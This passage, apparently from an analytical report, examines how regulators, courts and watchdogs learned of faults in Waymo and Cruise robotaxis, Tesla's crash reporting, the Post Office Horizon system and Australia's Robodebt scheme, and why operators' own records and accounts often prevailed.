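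| Austin ISD | Start of the school year to 20 November 2025 | Illegal passes of the district's buses | 19 |
| Austin ISD | Start of the school year to mid-January 2026 | Illegal passes of the district's buses | 24 |
| Atlanta Public Schools | May to 11 November 2025 | Passes of the city's school buses with the stop arm out | 6 |

Nineteen violations at 1.5 a week take about 13 weeks, so the district must have started counting in the second half of August, a month before Waymo's first linked citation. The district also counted every pass, whatever the reason, while Waymo counted only cases in which a car had stopped or was stopping and then moved off too soon. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told Ekbatani that some cars did not even stop. Waymo's description does not cover cars that never began to stop.

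Both counts can therefore be correct. But at least seven of the district's 19 violations are not among Waymo's 12, and more than seven if any of the 12 happened in another city. Some of these may fall outside Waymo's dates. If any had a different cause, violations of that kind would have continued even after a perfect repair of the August fault.

NHTSA avoided this problem by describing what the cars did instead of why they did it. Its letter of 3 December covered any case where a car passed a bus that was loading or unloading passengers, preparing to do so or finishing, and any case where a car passed a bus with its stop arm out. If NHTSA had used Waymo's description, the company could have answered every question truthfully and still left out the passes it could not explain.

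### Why the bus cameras worked

The regulator would have learned of a collision without help from a school district. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and sent the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, and passing a bus without hitting anything is not a reportable crash.

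Crash data for those months give some reason to think well of Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious crashes that Waymo had reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and other drivers' mistakes appeared to have caused most of them. But the crash reports would not have alerted a reader to the August release, the correction or the January violations in Austin, all of which happened in the same period.

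The bus cameras filled this gap because the district controlled them and had installed them to catch human drivers. Waymo could not decide what they recorded or which recordings to keep. The cameras detect cars that pass while the stop arm is out, so nobody has to recognise the danger and think of reporting it. Every bus had them, so the count was close to complete for one district and avoided the bias of relying on whoever happened to be filming. A robotaxi is also easy to identify on a recording.

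The cameras also miss what happens on streets without a camera-equipped bus, and they don't show which software version a passing car is running. They capture cars that fail to stop, so the recordings don't include a count of the Waymo cars that stopped correctly. Without that count, nobody outside the company can work out how often its cars fail to stop when they meet a bus.

One of Waymo's main replies, given by its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), was that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That is quite possible. Ekbatani gives a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers in Austin, or nearly 200 a week in a 36-week school year. Waymo's 1.5 a week was about 0.8% of that. If Waymo cars made up more than 0.8% of the traffic that met stopped buses,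 they were already doing better than the average driver before the fix. If they made up less, they were doing worse. The missing number is how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which the regulator requested in its letter.

A good average safety record would not excuse a fault that the company could remove from every car, and traffic law applies each time a car passes a stopped school bus. But comparing the cars with human drivers helps in judging how urgent the problem was, and whether taking the cars off the road during school hours would have made children safer or left them among worse drivers.

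### A wrong answer from Michigan

The most instructive violation came on 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, when an empty Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past.

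Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. There was no crash.

In this case the car had stopped as it should, and a person made the mistake. The November correction concerned cars that decided on their own to clear the way, so it could hardly have prevented this. A wrong answer from one worker may be a random slip. But if Waymo's system regularly shows its workers a poor picture or a confusing question, the fault is systematic, and the same mistake can recur with any car and any worker. NHTSA had already asked about this in a December letter, before the January event, requesting video of any remote assistance and an account of how Waymo designs its remote workers' screens.

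A bus camera would have shown a Waymo car that waited and then drove on, which looks exactly like the August fault. Outside evidence proved that the car had passed the bus, but the question and answer that explained why existed only in records that Waymo controlled.

### Checking whether the fix worked

When a single car fails, the best evidence on whether a fix works is the software version the car was running. Between 5 and 17 November, only part of Waymo's fleet had the correction. Someone who knew each car's version could have compared corrected and uncorrected cars on the same streets in the same weeks. The December letter asked for the version at the time of every incident, and the answers would show whether any of the district's five late violations involved corrected software.

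Staged tests are less informative than they look. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed. A car that fails in one encounter in 100, for example, would still pass 50 trials in a row about 60% of the time. A parking lot probably also lacks the moving traffic whose behaviour the software had misjudged.

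The district's count rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 in mid-January, so the problem had not gone away. Five violations in about eight weeks is below the old rate of 1.5 a week, but the difference could be due to chance. If holidays took up three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced an average of 7.5 violations in the remaining five, and five or fewer would occur by chance 24% of the time. The count to mid-January was therefore not enough to tell whether the fix had reduced the rate.

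NHTSA investigated again in November 2026, a year after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the agency had opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying it did so because most of the incidents had occurred after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

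Both statements can be true, because the later incidents may all have happened between November 2025 and March 2026. If so, the first correction was incomplete and a later change fixed the rest. Waymo's reply would also be substantial evidence if the cameras were still recording and the cars were still meeting school buses as often. There are roughly 20 school weeks between March and early November. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without a violation would put the rate in Austin below 0.15 a week with 95% confidence, which is a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025.

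The claim's weak point is that it covers only citations. The earliest event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to one, so passes could have occurred during a year without citations. The district's recordings or Waymo's logs of every encounter with a bus could test the claim.

### Closed freeway lanes, where nobody had cameras

Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes, where no outside body had a system of cameras. In April and May 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo suspended freeway driving in May but did not disclose details of the incidents at the time, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. The details became public with a recall in June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report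 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the work zone.

Waymo updated the software and returned to the freeways in the summer, but the problem recurred in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's summary of Waymo's next filing, lists eight cars that entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive. Three days later, three more cars entered a work zone marked with cones, and Waymo added further limits on 10 and 11 November. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

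California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The order became public only on 17 November, when a newspaper reported it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Two days later, Waymo filed the new recall. The recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

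At least seven of the 11 incidents seem to have become public only through Waymo's filing. Before the filing, the department had described two events. Three cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. These account for at most four of the 11, and only three if the filing leaves out the car on Interstate 280. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* places the three cars on Route 101 on 5 November, while the summary of the filing has a group of three on 9 November. There may have been two such groups, or one of the dates may be wrong, but neither possibility raises the number of cars that the department had described.

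The Austin school district listed more violations than Waymo did, but Waymo produced the longer list for freeways. A driver filmed one of its cars on Interstate 280, and the video drew more than 3.3 million views. There is no such video when a car with no passenger drives between cones at night. To learn of faults like this, overseers depend on the operator's monitoring and on a legal duty to hand over the results, unless road crews start recording what enters their work zones.

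In the freeway case, too, incidents recurred after attempted fixes. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported the California regulator's point that the November events had followed corrective actions after similar incidents in May. The regulator made the return to freeways conditional on evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This puts the burden of proof on Waymo, whereas with the school buses, Waymo declared the problem solved and the district had to show otherwise while the cars kept driving.

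### Complaints, citations, journalists and whistleblowers

Complaints can describe things no street camera would record. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told reporters that his car sped up among construction signs and lights while police chased it. His account appears in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, along with the compensation Waymo gave him, three free rides worth up to $40 each. But some incidents may draw no complaint because nobody affected notices them. The car that passed the bus on 12 January was empty, and the children on the bus had no reason to know that anything unusual had happened. Passengers also tend to complain to the company, which holds the complaints, so NHTSA had to ask Waymo how many it had received.

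A citation is stronger evidence of a single event because it gives a date and place, is based on a legal standard, and the company can contest it. The number of citations, however, depends on enforcement as well as on how often the fault occurs. According to Freedom Bunker, California's police could not cite a company for its driverless cars' violations until new rules took effect in 2026, so a low number of citations there before then would have been very weak evidence that violations were rare. The offence is also the same whether a car edges forward as the stop arm folds or drives past a child in the road.

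Journalists turned scattered recordings into public evidence. A television report prompted the federal investigation, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained videos of all six Atlanta cases, and another newspaper uncovered the freeway order. Reporters can publish within days and need no legal power to ask questions. But they follow what is visible and striking, and the mismatch between news reports and California's collision records shows that press coverage is a poor guide to the number of incidents. The television report was enough to justify an investigation, but the regulator could not have learned from it how many other cases there had been.

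No whistleblower appears in the published accounts of either Waymo case. An insider could have supplied information that the bus cameras did not capture, such as the software version in each car or what managers knew on 5 November when the company wrote to the school district. But an engineer may have seen only one team's part of the problem or may have a grievance. Speaking up may also put the engineer's career at risk, so an overseer cannot count on someone coming forward or take silence as a good sign. An insider's account is most useful when it identifies a particular document or log that the overseer can then demand from the company.

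## What courts and watchdogs were told about Horizon and Robodebt

Horizon added up sales and cash at British post offices, and Robodebt divided Australian welfare recipients' annual wages by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. Neither system was AI. Nobody outside the two operators had an independent record like the Austin school district's camera footage, and the operators' accounts prevailed for years.

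### A shortfall that existed only in the accounts

The Post Office ran Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu built and maintained. Sub-postmasters, self-employed people who run branches under contract, used it at the counter, and the Post Office held them liable for money that the accounts showed as missing. The main public record of the faults is Mr Justice Fraser's High Court judgment in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), a case that about 555 claimants brought.

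Horizon did simple arithmetic on about six million transactions a day. Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, quotes an expert witness, Dr Worden, on why accountants trust double-entry bookkeeping. When a trader buys a sheep for five shillings, he records five shillings less in money and five shillings more in sheep, so the total stays the same. If he forgets one entry, the total changes and he knows at once that he has made a mistake. Checking the books against the actual cash and stock takes more work, so people do it less often, and when they find a discrepancy, it is hard to tell which transaction caused it.

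This safeguard doesn't help when software repeats a whole transaction, because both entries repeat and the books still balance. The Dalmellington bug, named after a Scottish village, repeated transactions in this way. Some sub-postmasters also served a second site, such as a village hall, and took cash there in a sealed pouch. On arrival they scanned the pouch's barcode to record the cash. Under certain conditions the screen failed to close afterwards, and each further press of Enter recorded the same pouch again. In October 2015, Horizon recorded one £8,000 delivery four times. The accounts showed £32,000 but the till held £8,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

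*Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 entries and dates the effects of this bug from 2010 to 2015. Fraser found that the Callendar Square bug had affected branches from 2000 to 2010, but several others lasted only weeks or months, and at least five had no effect on branch accounts. One entry covers faults that earlier repairs had introduced.

Horizon recorded nearly every transaction correctly, but its low overall error rate was little help in judging whether a particular sub-postmaster had taken money. At six million transactions a day, an error rate of one in ten million would still have produced about 220 false entries a year. The Post Office pursued branches with unexplained shortfalls, which is where such entries would turn up.

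### What Fujitsu had on file

Fujitsu's support staff described recurring problems in known-error logs, or KELs, and tracked individual reports in tickets called PEAKs. For one set of faults, linked to replacing counter equipment, Fraser cites a KEL created in 2000 and last updated in 2007, and another from 2002 that noted cases up to 2009. Fujitsu engineers could use these records to check whether other branches had reported the same symptoms, but sub-postmasters could not. In the group case, the Post Office at first resisted disclosing the KELs, arguing that they were irrelevant and belonged to Fujitsu.

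Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the first version of Horizon, these could look as if they came from the branch. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible, but Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that his team had done it, and the court found that the access existed. Even if nobody misused it, this access weakened the prosecutions, because the Post Office usually argued that only someone in the branch could have caused the loss.

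The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the 1999 rollout that Horizon could produce false losses. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this. Yet between 2000 and autumn 2013, the Post Office prosecuted people in England and Wales based on Horizon data, and each time it claimed or implied that the data were wholly reliable. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases. Across the United Kingdom, many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted, and many thousands were wrongly held responsible for losses.

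### Why defendants could not prove Horizon wrong

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working before they could rely on its records. Parliament dropped the requirement because it was burdensome in cases where nobody doubted the computer. The presumption replaced it as the Post Office was introducing Horizon in its branches.

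A defendant could in principle rebut the presumption that Horizon was reliable. If she raised a real doubt, the prosecution had to prove its reliability. But the material that could raise such a doubt was in Fujitsu's known error logs, tickets and full transaction data. A sub-postmaster could count the cash and print recent transactions, but this only confirmed that the till held less than Horizon showed.

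Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, faced the same difficulty in a civil case. He blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £26,000, and the Post Office sued him for the money. In 2007 the High Court held that, because he had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He had no lawyer and no access to Fujitsu's internal records. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

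The presumption was only part of the problem. As a prosecutor, the Post Office already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Without the presumption, the Post Office could still have called a Fujitsu witness to say that Horizon was working, and a defendant without the KELs could hardly have challenged that testimony. A useful reform would therefore have to shift the burden of proof and give defendants the provider's fault records. It would also have to allow for routine evidence, since courts could not function if prosecutors had to prove that every phone that had sent a text message was working properly.

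In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. The presumption was still in force when the call closed that April.

### How sub-postmasters obtained the records

Sub-postmasters had complained about Horizon almost from the day it was installed, but each complaint concerned one branch, and the Post Office could blame the person who ran it. In 2009 they formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. In March 2017 the High Court made a group litigation order, which let the claimants combine their cases and share the cost of experts. With the Known Error Logs (KELs) and thousands of tickets in evidence, the experts could look for a fault across many branches and years. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the court's two main judgments accepted the claimants' main arguments without reservation.

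Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, deals mostly with the victims' suffering and compensation. It states conclusions about what staff knew but leaves much of the detail to later volumes. In mid-November 2026, the inquiry's website still listed only Volume 1. The remaining volumes are to appear together, after the people they criticise have had a chance to respond. One of them will return to the version of Horizon that branches have used since 2017. The inquiry had assumed this version was much more robust, but evidence from Fujitsu and from sub-postmasters has cast some doubt on that.

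### How averaging created a debt

Robodebt's fault was in its rule, so finding it didn't require a log. Australian welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payments depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held only annual figures from employers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights in the year and, if the result was higher than what the recipient had reported, treated the difference as possible undeclared income. Recipients could submit evidence to the contrary. If they didn't, or if the evidence didn't settle the matter, the department demanded repayment.

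Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the other 13. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages out at $1,000 a fortnight. The scheme therefore infers that she hid $1,000 in each fortnight on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (an invented rule, simpler than the real one), she appears to have received $450 too much each time:

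$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1000 - 100) = 5850$$

She would get a demand for $5,850 although she owed nothing. The calculation is right only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits do not. Michigan's MiDAS system had the same fault with quarterly wages.

Unlike a sub-postmaster, this woman might have had the evidence to clear herself, namely old payslips. But the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, and few people keep payslips that long. Department staff had previously used averaging only after looking for better information. Robodebt applied it automatically to anyone who did not respond, which made it possible to plan 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion.

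### The legal advice that the Ombudsman did not get

The Department of Human Services built and ran Robodebt, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In December 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaged income was not a lawful basis for calculating entitlements. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law might have to change. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee the following month left out both the averaging and the legal problem, and the committee approved it.

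By January 2017, newspapers were carrying many reports of false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had opened an investigation. On Sunday 15 January, officials from Human Services and Social Services held a conference call to prepare for a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff. Human Services said it used averaging only as a "last resort". The next day, Social Services asked one of its lawyers, Anne Pulford, whether that was lawful. Pulford later recalled talking about a need to find a legal basis for it. The written question did not mention that a computer would apply the method automatically. On 24 January, Pulford answered with a qualified yes, and said that this was general advice given without details of the information used. It was the department's second legal opinion, and was much more favourable to the scheme than the first.

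On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice on averaging, past or present. Pulford found the 2014 advice and said it fell within the request. A colleague disagreed at first, because the letter mentioned averaging as a last resort, but Pulford's manager supported her. By the morning of 23 February, the draft reply included both opinions, but the version sent that afternoon included only the new one.

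The gap came to light within a day because Human Services had already given the Ombudsman the ministerial briefing of February 2015, which referred to advice that the law would have to change. The Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for that advice. On 1 March, Social Services sent both opinions and explained why they differed. It claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the legal concerns, that Social Services had changed its view as a result, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found all three claims misleading. Like the later scheme, the earlier proposal gave people a chance to respond and averaged the income of those who didn't.

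Meanwhile, Human Services was working on the text of the Ombudsman's report. After the Ombudsman's office shared an outline, one official wrote that the department had a great opportunity to "effectively co-write the report", since investigators short of time could copy and paste its wording. Another wanted to remove "problem areas", especially the sections on accuracy and fairness. The department was trying to influence the findings as well as the facts, whereas overseers often show drafts to the organisations they investigate to catch factual mistakes.

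### The analysis that disappeared from the report

A 10 March 2017 draft of the Ombudsman's report had an appendix in which the Ombudsman's own staff described the averaging in detail, identified its defects and concluded that the law did not authorise it. Someone removed the appendix before publication, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission notes that the removal has not been explained. This evidence complicates the conclusion that the departments simply deceived the Ombudsman.

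The report published on 10 April stated that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department at the time. This was true in that the computer correctly divided annual income by 26, but it did not settle whether the annual figure could show what someone had earned in a given fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Ombudsman also determined that the scheme complied with the law. Human Services had paused the scheme in January to make improvements. After the report, it resumed the scheme, and ministers and officials cited the report to defend it.

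A month earlier, on 8 March, a tribunal had reached the opposite conclusion. Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could at most justify further enquiries and could not prove a debt. In the case before him, he could compare the result with the claimant's evidence that she had not worked throughout the period. A lawyer at Human Services advised against an appeal, saying the ruling involved no error of law and no important principle. The department predicted in a summary that the tribunal's second tier would reach the same decision.

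By 19 April, staff were compiling a list of ten decisions in which the tribunal had overturned debts from the online scheme. One official had warned that leaving such a ruling uncontested would "open up Pandora's box". But accepting a ruling in a single case cost the department only that debt, and without an appeal, the question did not reach a higher court. The scheme continued for more than two years.

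Litigation finally ended Robodebt. Welfare recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019, with help from a legal aid service. That September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the income averaging did not comply with the law. The government later stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, cancelled the earlier ones and promised to repay the money.

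### Whom the corruption investigation blamed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC first decided not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the NACC's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent delegate reversed the decision. The NACC began its investigation in April 2025, heard 39 witnesses in private, and reported in March 2026.

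| Person | What the Royal Commission found or raised | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Failed to ensure that Cabinet learned of the averaging | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled officers of Social Services in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary at Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
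| Catherine Halbert, group manager at Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Took part in misleading a Cabinet committee and tried to keep the legal problem from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
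| Scott Morrison, social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister | May have known that the Cabinet proposal was misleading, or avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

Halbert had worked on the replies to the Ombudsman but was not involved when Social Services dropped its objections in 2015. She had to work out what had happened from old emails and from colleagues who claimed not to remember. Wilson had been involved in 2015, and the Deputy Commissioner who led the investigation concluded that she must have known the 1 March explanation was wrong.

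The finding that Wilson also removed the 2014 advice from the first reply is less certain, because no document shows who did it. Wilson first said she could not recall making the change, then conceded that she probably had. The Deputy Commissioner inferred that she feared being blamed if the Ombudsman declared the scheme unlawful. The investigation did not adopt all of the Royal Commission's findings against her. It did not accept that she had deliberately withheld the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, partly because the deleted appendix showed that the Ombudsman's staff had understood the scheme without them. It also considered that officials could not realistically be expected to produce legal advice at the first planning meeting in January.

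Wilson denied intending to mislead. Her lawyers argued that she had sought legal advice as soon as she heard about the averaging, had little time to check the final reply and had nothing to gain from the scheme. The Deputy Commissioner answered that Wilson had spent nearly three hours on the reply and could have asked for more time.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities, and their key admissions to it are not admissible in a criminal court. The Deputy Commissioner thought that without those admissions, a jury could not rule out an innocent explanation for Wilson's conduct. The Anti-Corruption Commission also made no recommendations, because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on preparing budgets and answering the Ombudsman.

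### How a false account gains authority

In both countries, the operator could use an overseer's decision as new evidence that its system worked. After a jury convicted the sub-postmaster Seema Misra in 2010, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would deter other defendants from blaming Horizon. The Post Office could then tell later courts and journalists that earlier courts had accepted Horizon's figures, although those courts had not seen the KELs. Human Services used the Ombudsman's report in much the same way. The courts and the Ombudsman were independent, but much of the evidence they relied on came from the operators.

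Better documents could have changed the outcome of the Horizon trials, since a defendant with the right entry from the Known Error Log (KEL) could have shown that other branches had the same problem. They would have helped less with Robodebt, because the Ombudsman received the 2014 legal advice almost six weeks before publishing its report, and its staff had worked out the legal defect for themselves. An overseer also has to be willing to publish what it finds. The Ombudsman could have tested the claim of accuracy without legal advice by taking a random sample of debts and obtaining payslips from the employers.

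The Ombudsman's office also benefited from asking more than one department for records. It learned of the advice that Social Services had left out because Human Services had handed over a briefing that mentioned it. A court that heard only from the Post Office and Fujitsu was less likely to find such a contradiction, because both had an interest in defending Horizon.

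## What regulators were told by Cruise, Tesla and OpenAI, and when

On 3 October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on a crash the night before. The DMV later said that Cruise had not mentioned that the car dragged a woman along the street, and that the DMV had learned this from another government agency.

An overseer may lack a fact because the company deliberately hid it (concealment) or left it out for some other reason (omission). Sometimes nobody at the company knows yet (late discovery), or some employees know but take too long to tell the people who deal with regulators (slow escalation). These cases look the same from outside, and telling them apart takes evidence of who in the company knew what, and when. That evidence is unusually detailed for Cruise.

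### How the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The Nissan's driver fled. The impact threw the woman in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

According to Cruise, the car misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact and pulled forward. The manoeuvre was meant to get the car to a safe place to stop. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California states in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the car also failed to detect a person underneath it. Luu, whose notes follow a later investigation hour by hour, reports that the software allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because one wheel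 was spinning on the woman's leg, and the software classified the difference in wheel speeds as a sensor fault.

Any Cruise car with this software could have done the same, so the fault was systematic. The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, said no. Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems a month later.

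### What Cruise's staff knew by morning

The car sent two short recordings within minutes of the crash, but neither showed the dragging. A 45-second recording showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise knew, because the company's system notified staff only once it had processed all the data from the car, at 6:28 a.m.

A contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car stopped. His photographs were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m., and more than 100 employees opened the database after 5 a.m. The database does not record who looked at the photographs.

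At 12:53 a.m., Cruise issued a press statement that blamed the Nissan and did not mention the dragging. Employees said they did not know about the dragging at the time, and the evidence mostly supports them. The first known internal message about it came at 3:45 a.m., when Matt Wood, a director of systems integrity, wrote in a chat channel with 77 members that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths. At 6:45 a.m., senior managers, who by then knew about the dragging, discussed whether to change the statement or give the media the full video, and decided to do neither.

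### A video instead of an explanation

By the time the briefings began, more than 100 Cruise employees knew of the dragging, including some of those who would speak to officials. They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to notice the dragging and ask about it. But the video had no sound and showed nine camera views at once, and the dragging was visible in only one.

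Wood played the video over a poor internet connection to an adviser to San Francisco's mayor, then to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, and then to the DMV and the highway patrol. During the NHTSA meeting the picture froze or went black at key moments, including just after the first impact. Cruise's staff stayed silent when this happened, according to Gizmodo. They had discussed the dragging among themselves less than 90 minutes before the meeting.

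That afternoon, Wood showed the same video several times to the city's transport agency, police and fire department, this time without technical trouble. The officials saw the dragging and asked about it. Relying on the video to inform officials could therefore work, but only if the connection held and somebody watched the right part of the screen. Cruise could have removed both risks by telling officials about the dragging.

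Cruise gave the DMV a copy of the full video on 13 October, after the department asked for one. On 16 October the DMV said it did not believe it had seen the full video at the first meeting.

The written reports are harder to excuse, because no bad connection affected them. Cruise uploaded the full video to NHTSA at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October and filed its first crash report at 2:37 p.m. The report had to describe what happened after the crash, but it left out the dragging. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, yet Cruise's second report, on 11 October, left it out too. The paralegal who filed that report had checked for updates beforehand, but nobody had said to add anything. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in a crash report on 2 November, a month after the crash.

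### The finding on intent and the later admission

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with the authorities, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Early news reports had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and managers became fixated on correcting them.

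Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that managers or employees had intended to mislead regulators, which is weaker than finding that none of them had.

Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and two General Motors companies, one of which owned about 79% of Cruise. All three had a strong interest in what the firm concluded about intent, which can turn a bad report into a crime. But Cruise gave the firm unlimited access to staff and documents, the firm criticised its clients harshly, and Cruise published the result. The more serious weakness is that the firm interviewed no regulators. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV, so the firm relied mainly on Cruise's records and its employees' memories on that point.

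Shortly after 1 a.m., a government-affairs executive asked Wood for a clip that ended as the woman landed in front of the car. The request proves little about the dragging, even though it looks bad. It came more than two hours before the first known message about the dragging, and the firm concluded that staff had not shown the clip to regulators. The request does show that the company was eager to establish the other driver's guilt.

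In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation". It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. The charge concerned the written reporting, whereas the law firm Quinn Emanuel had assessed the company's dealings with officials as a whole. The charge never went to trial, and a company may have good commercial reasons to settle. Even so, the admission makes the firm's conclusion poor evidence that Cruise acted in good faith throughout.

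Cruise's employees had pointed to the video they uploaded on 3 October as proof that they meant to be open. NHTSA said that it had requested the video and found the omission by watching it. On that account, Cruise deserves some credit for candour for handing over the video, but less than if it had pointed out what the video showed.

NHTSA also fined Cruise $1.5 million in a consent order over several incomplete crash reports. Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. The order lasts at least two years and requires Cruise to report data including its mileage, the number of cars in operation and traffic violations. This would give NHTSA the exposure figures that it had to ask Waymo for in the school-bus case.

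California acted more quickly. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. In December, the Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered a settlement in January 2024.

### Tesla's late crash reports

Most Teslas belong to private owners, who are supposed to supervise the driver-assistance software, so their crashes are not failures of a public service. But in January 2026 Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin without human supervision, using the same underlying software, according to Electrek (2026). How reliably Tesla finds and reports crashes therefore matters for its robotaxis too.

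In August 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 of them. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla submitted many in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

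The batch fits that explanation, since repairing a broken data feed could release a backlog all at once, but it would also fit a company that had let known crashes pile up. The deadline runs from the day Tesla receives notice, so the dispute depends on what the company knew and when. The delay was late discovery if the data never reached Tesla, but slow escalation if an employee had read about a crash and the report then sat for months.

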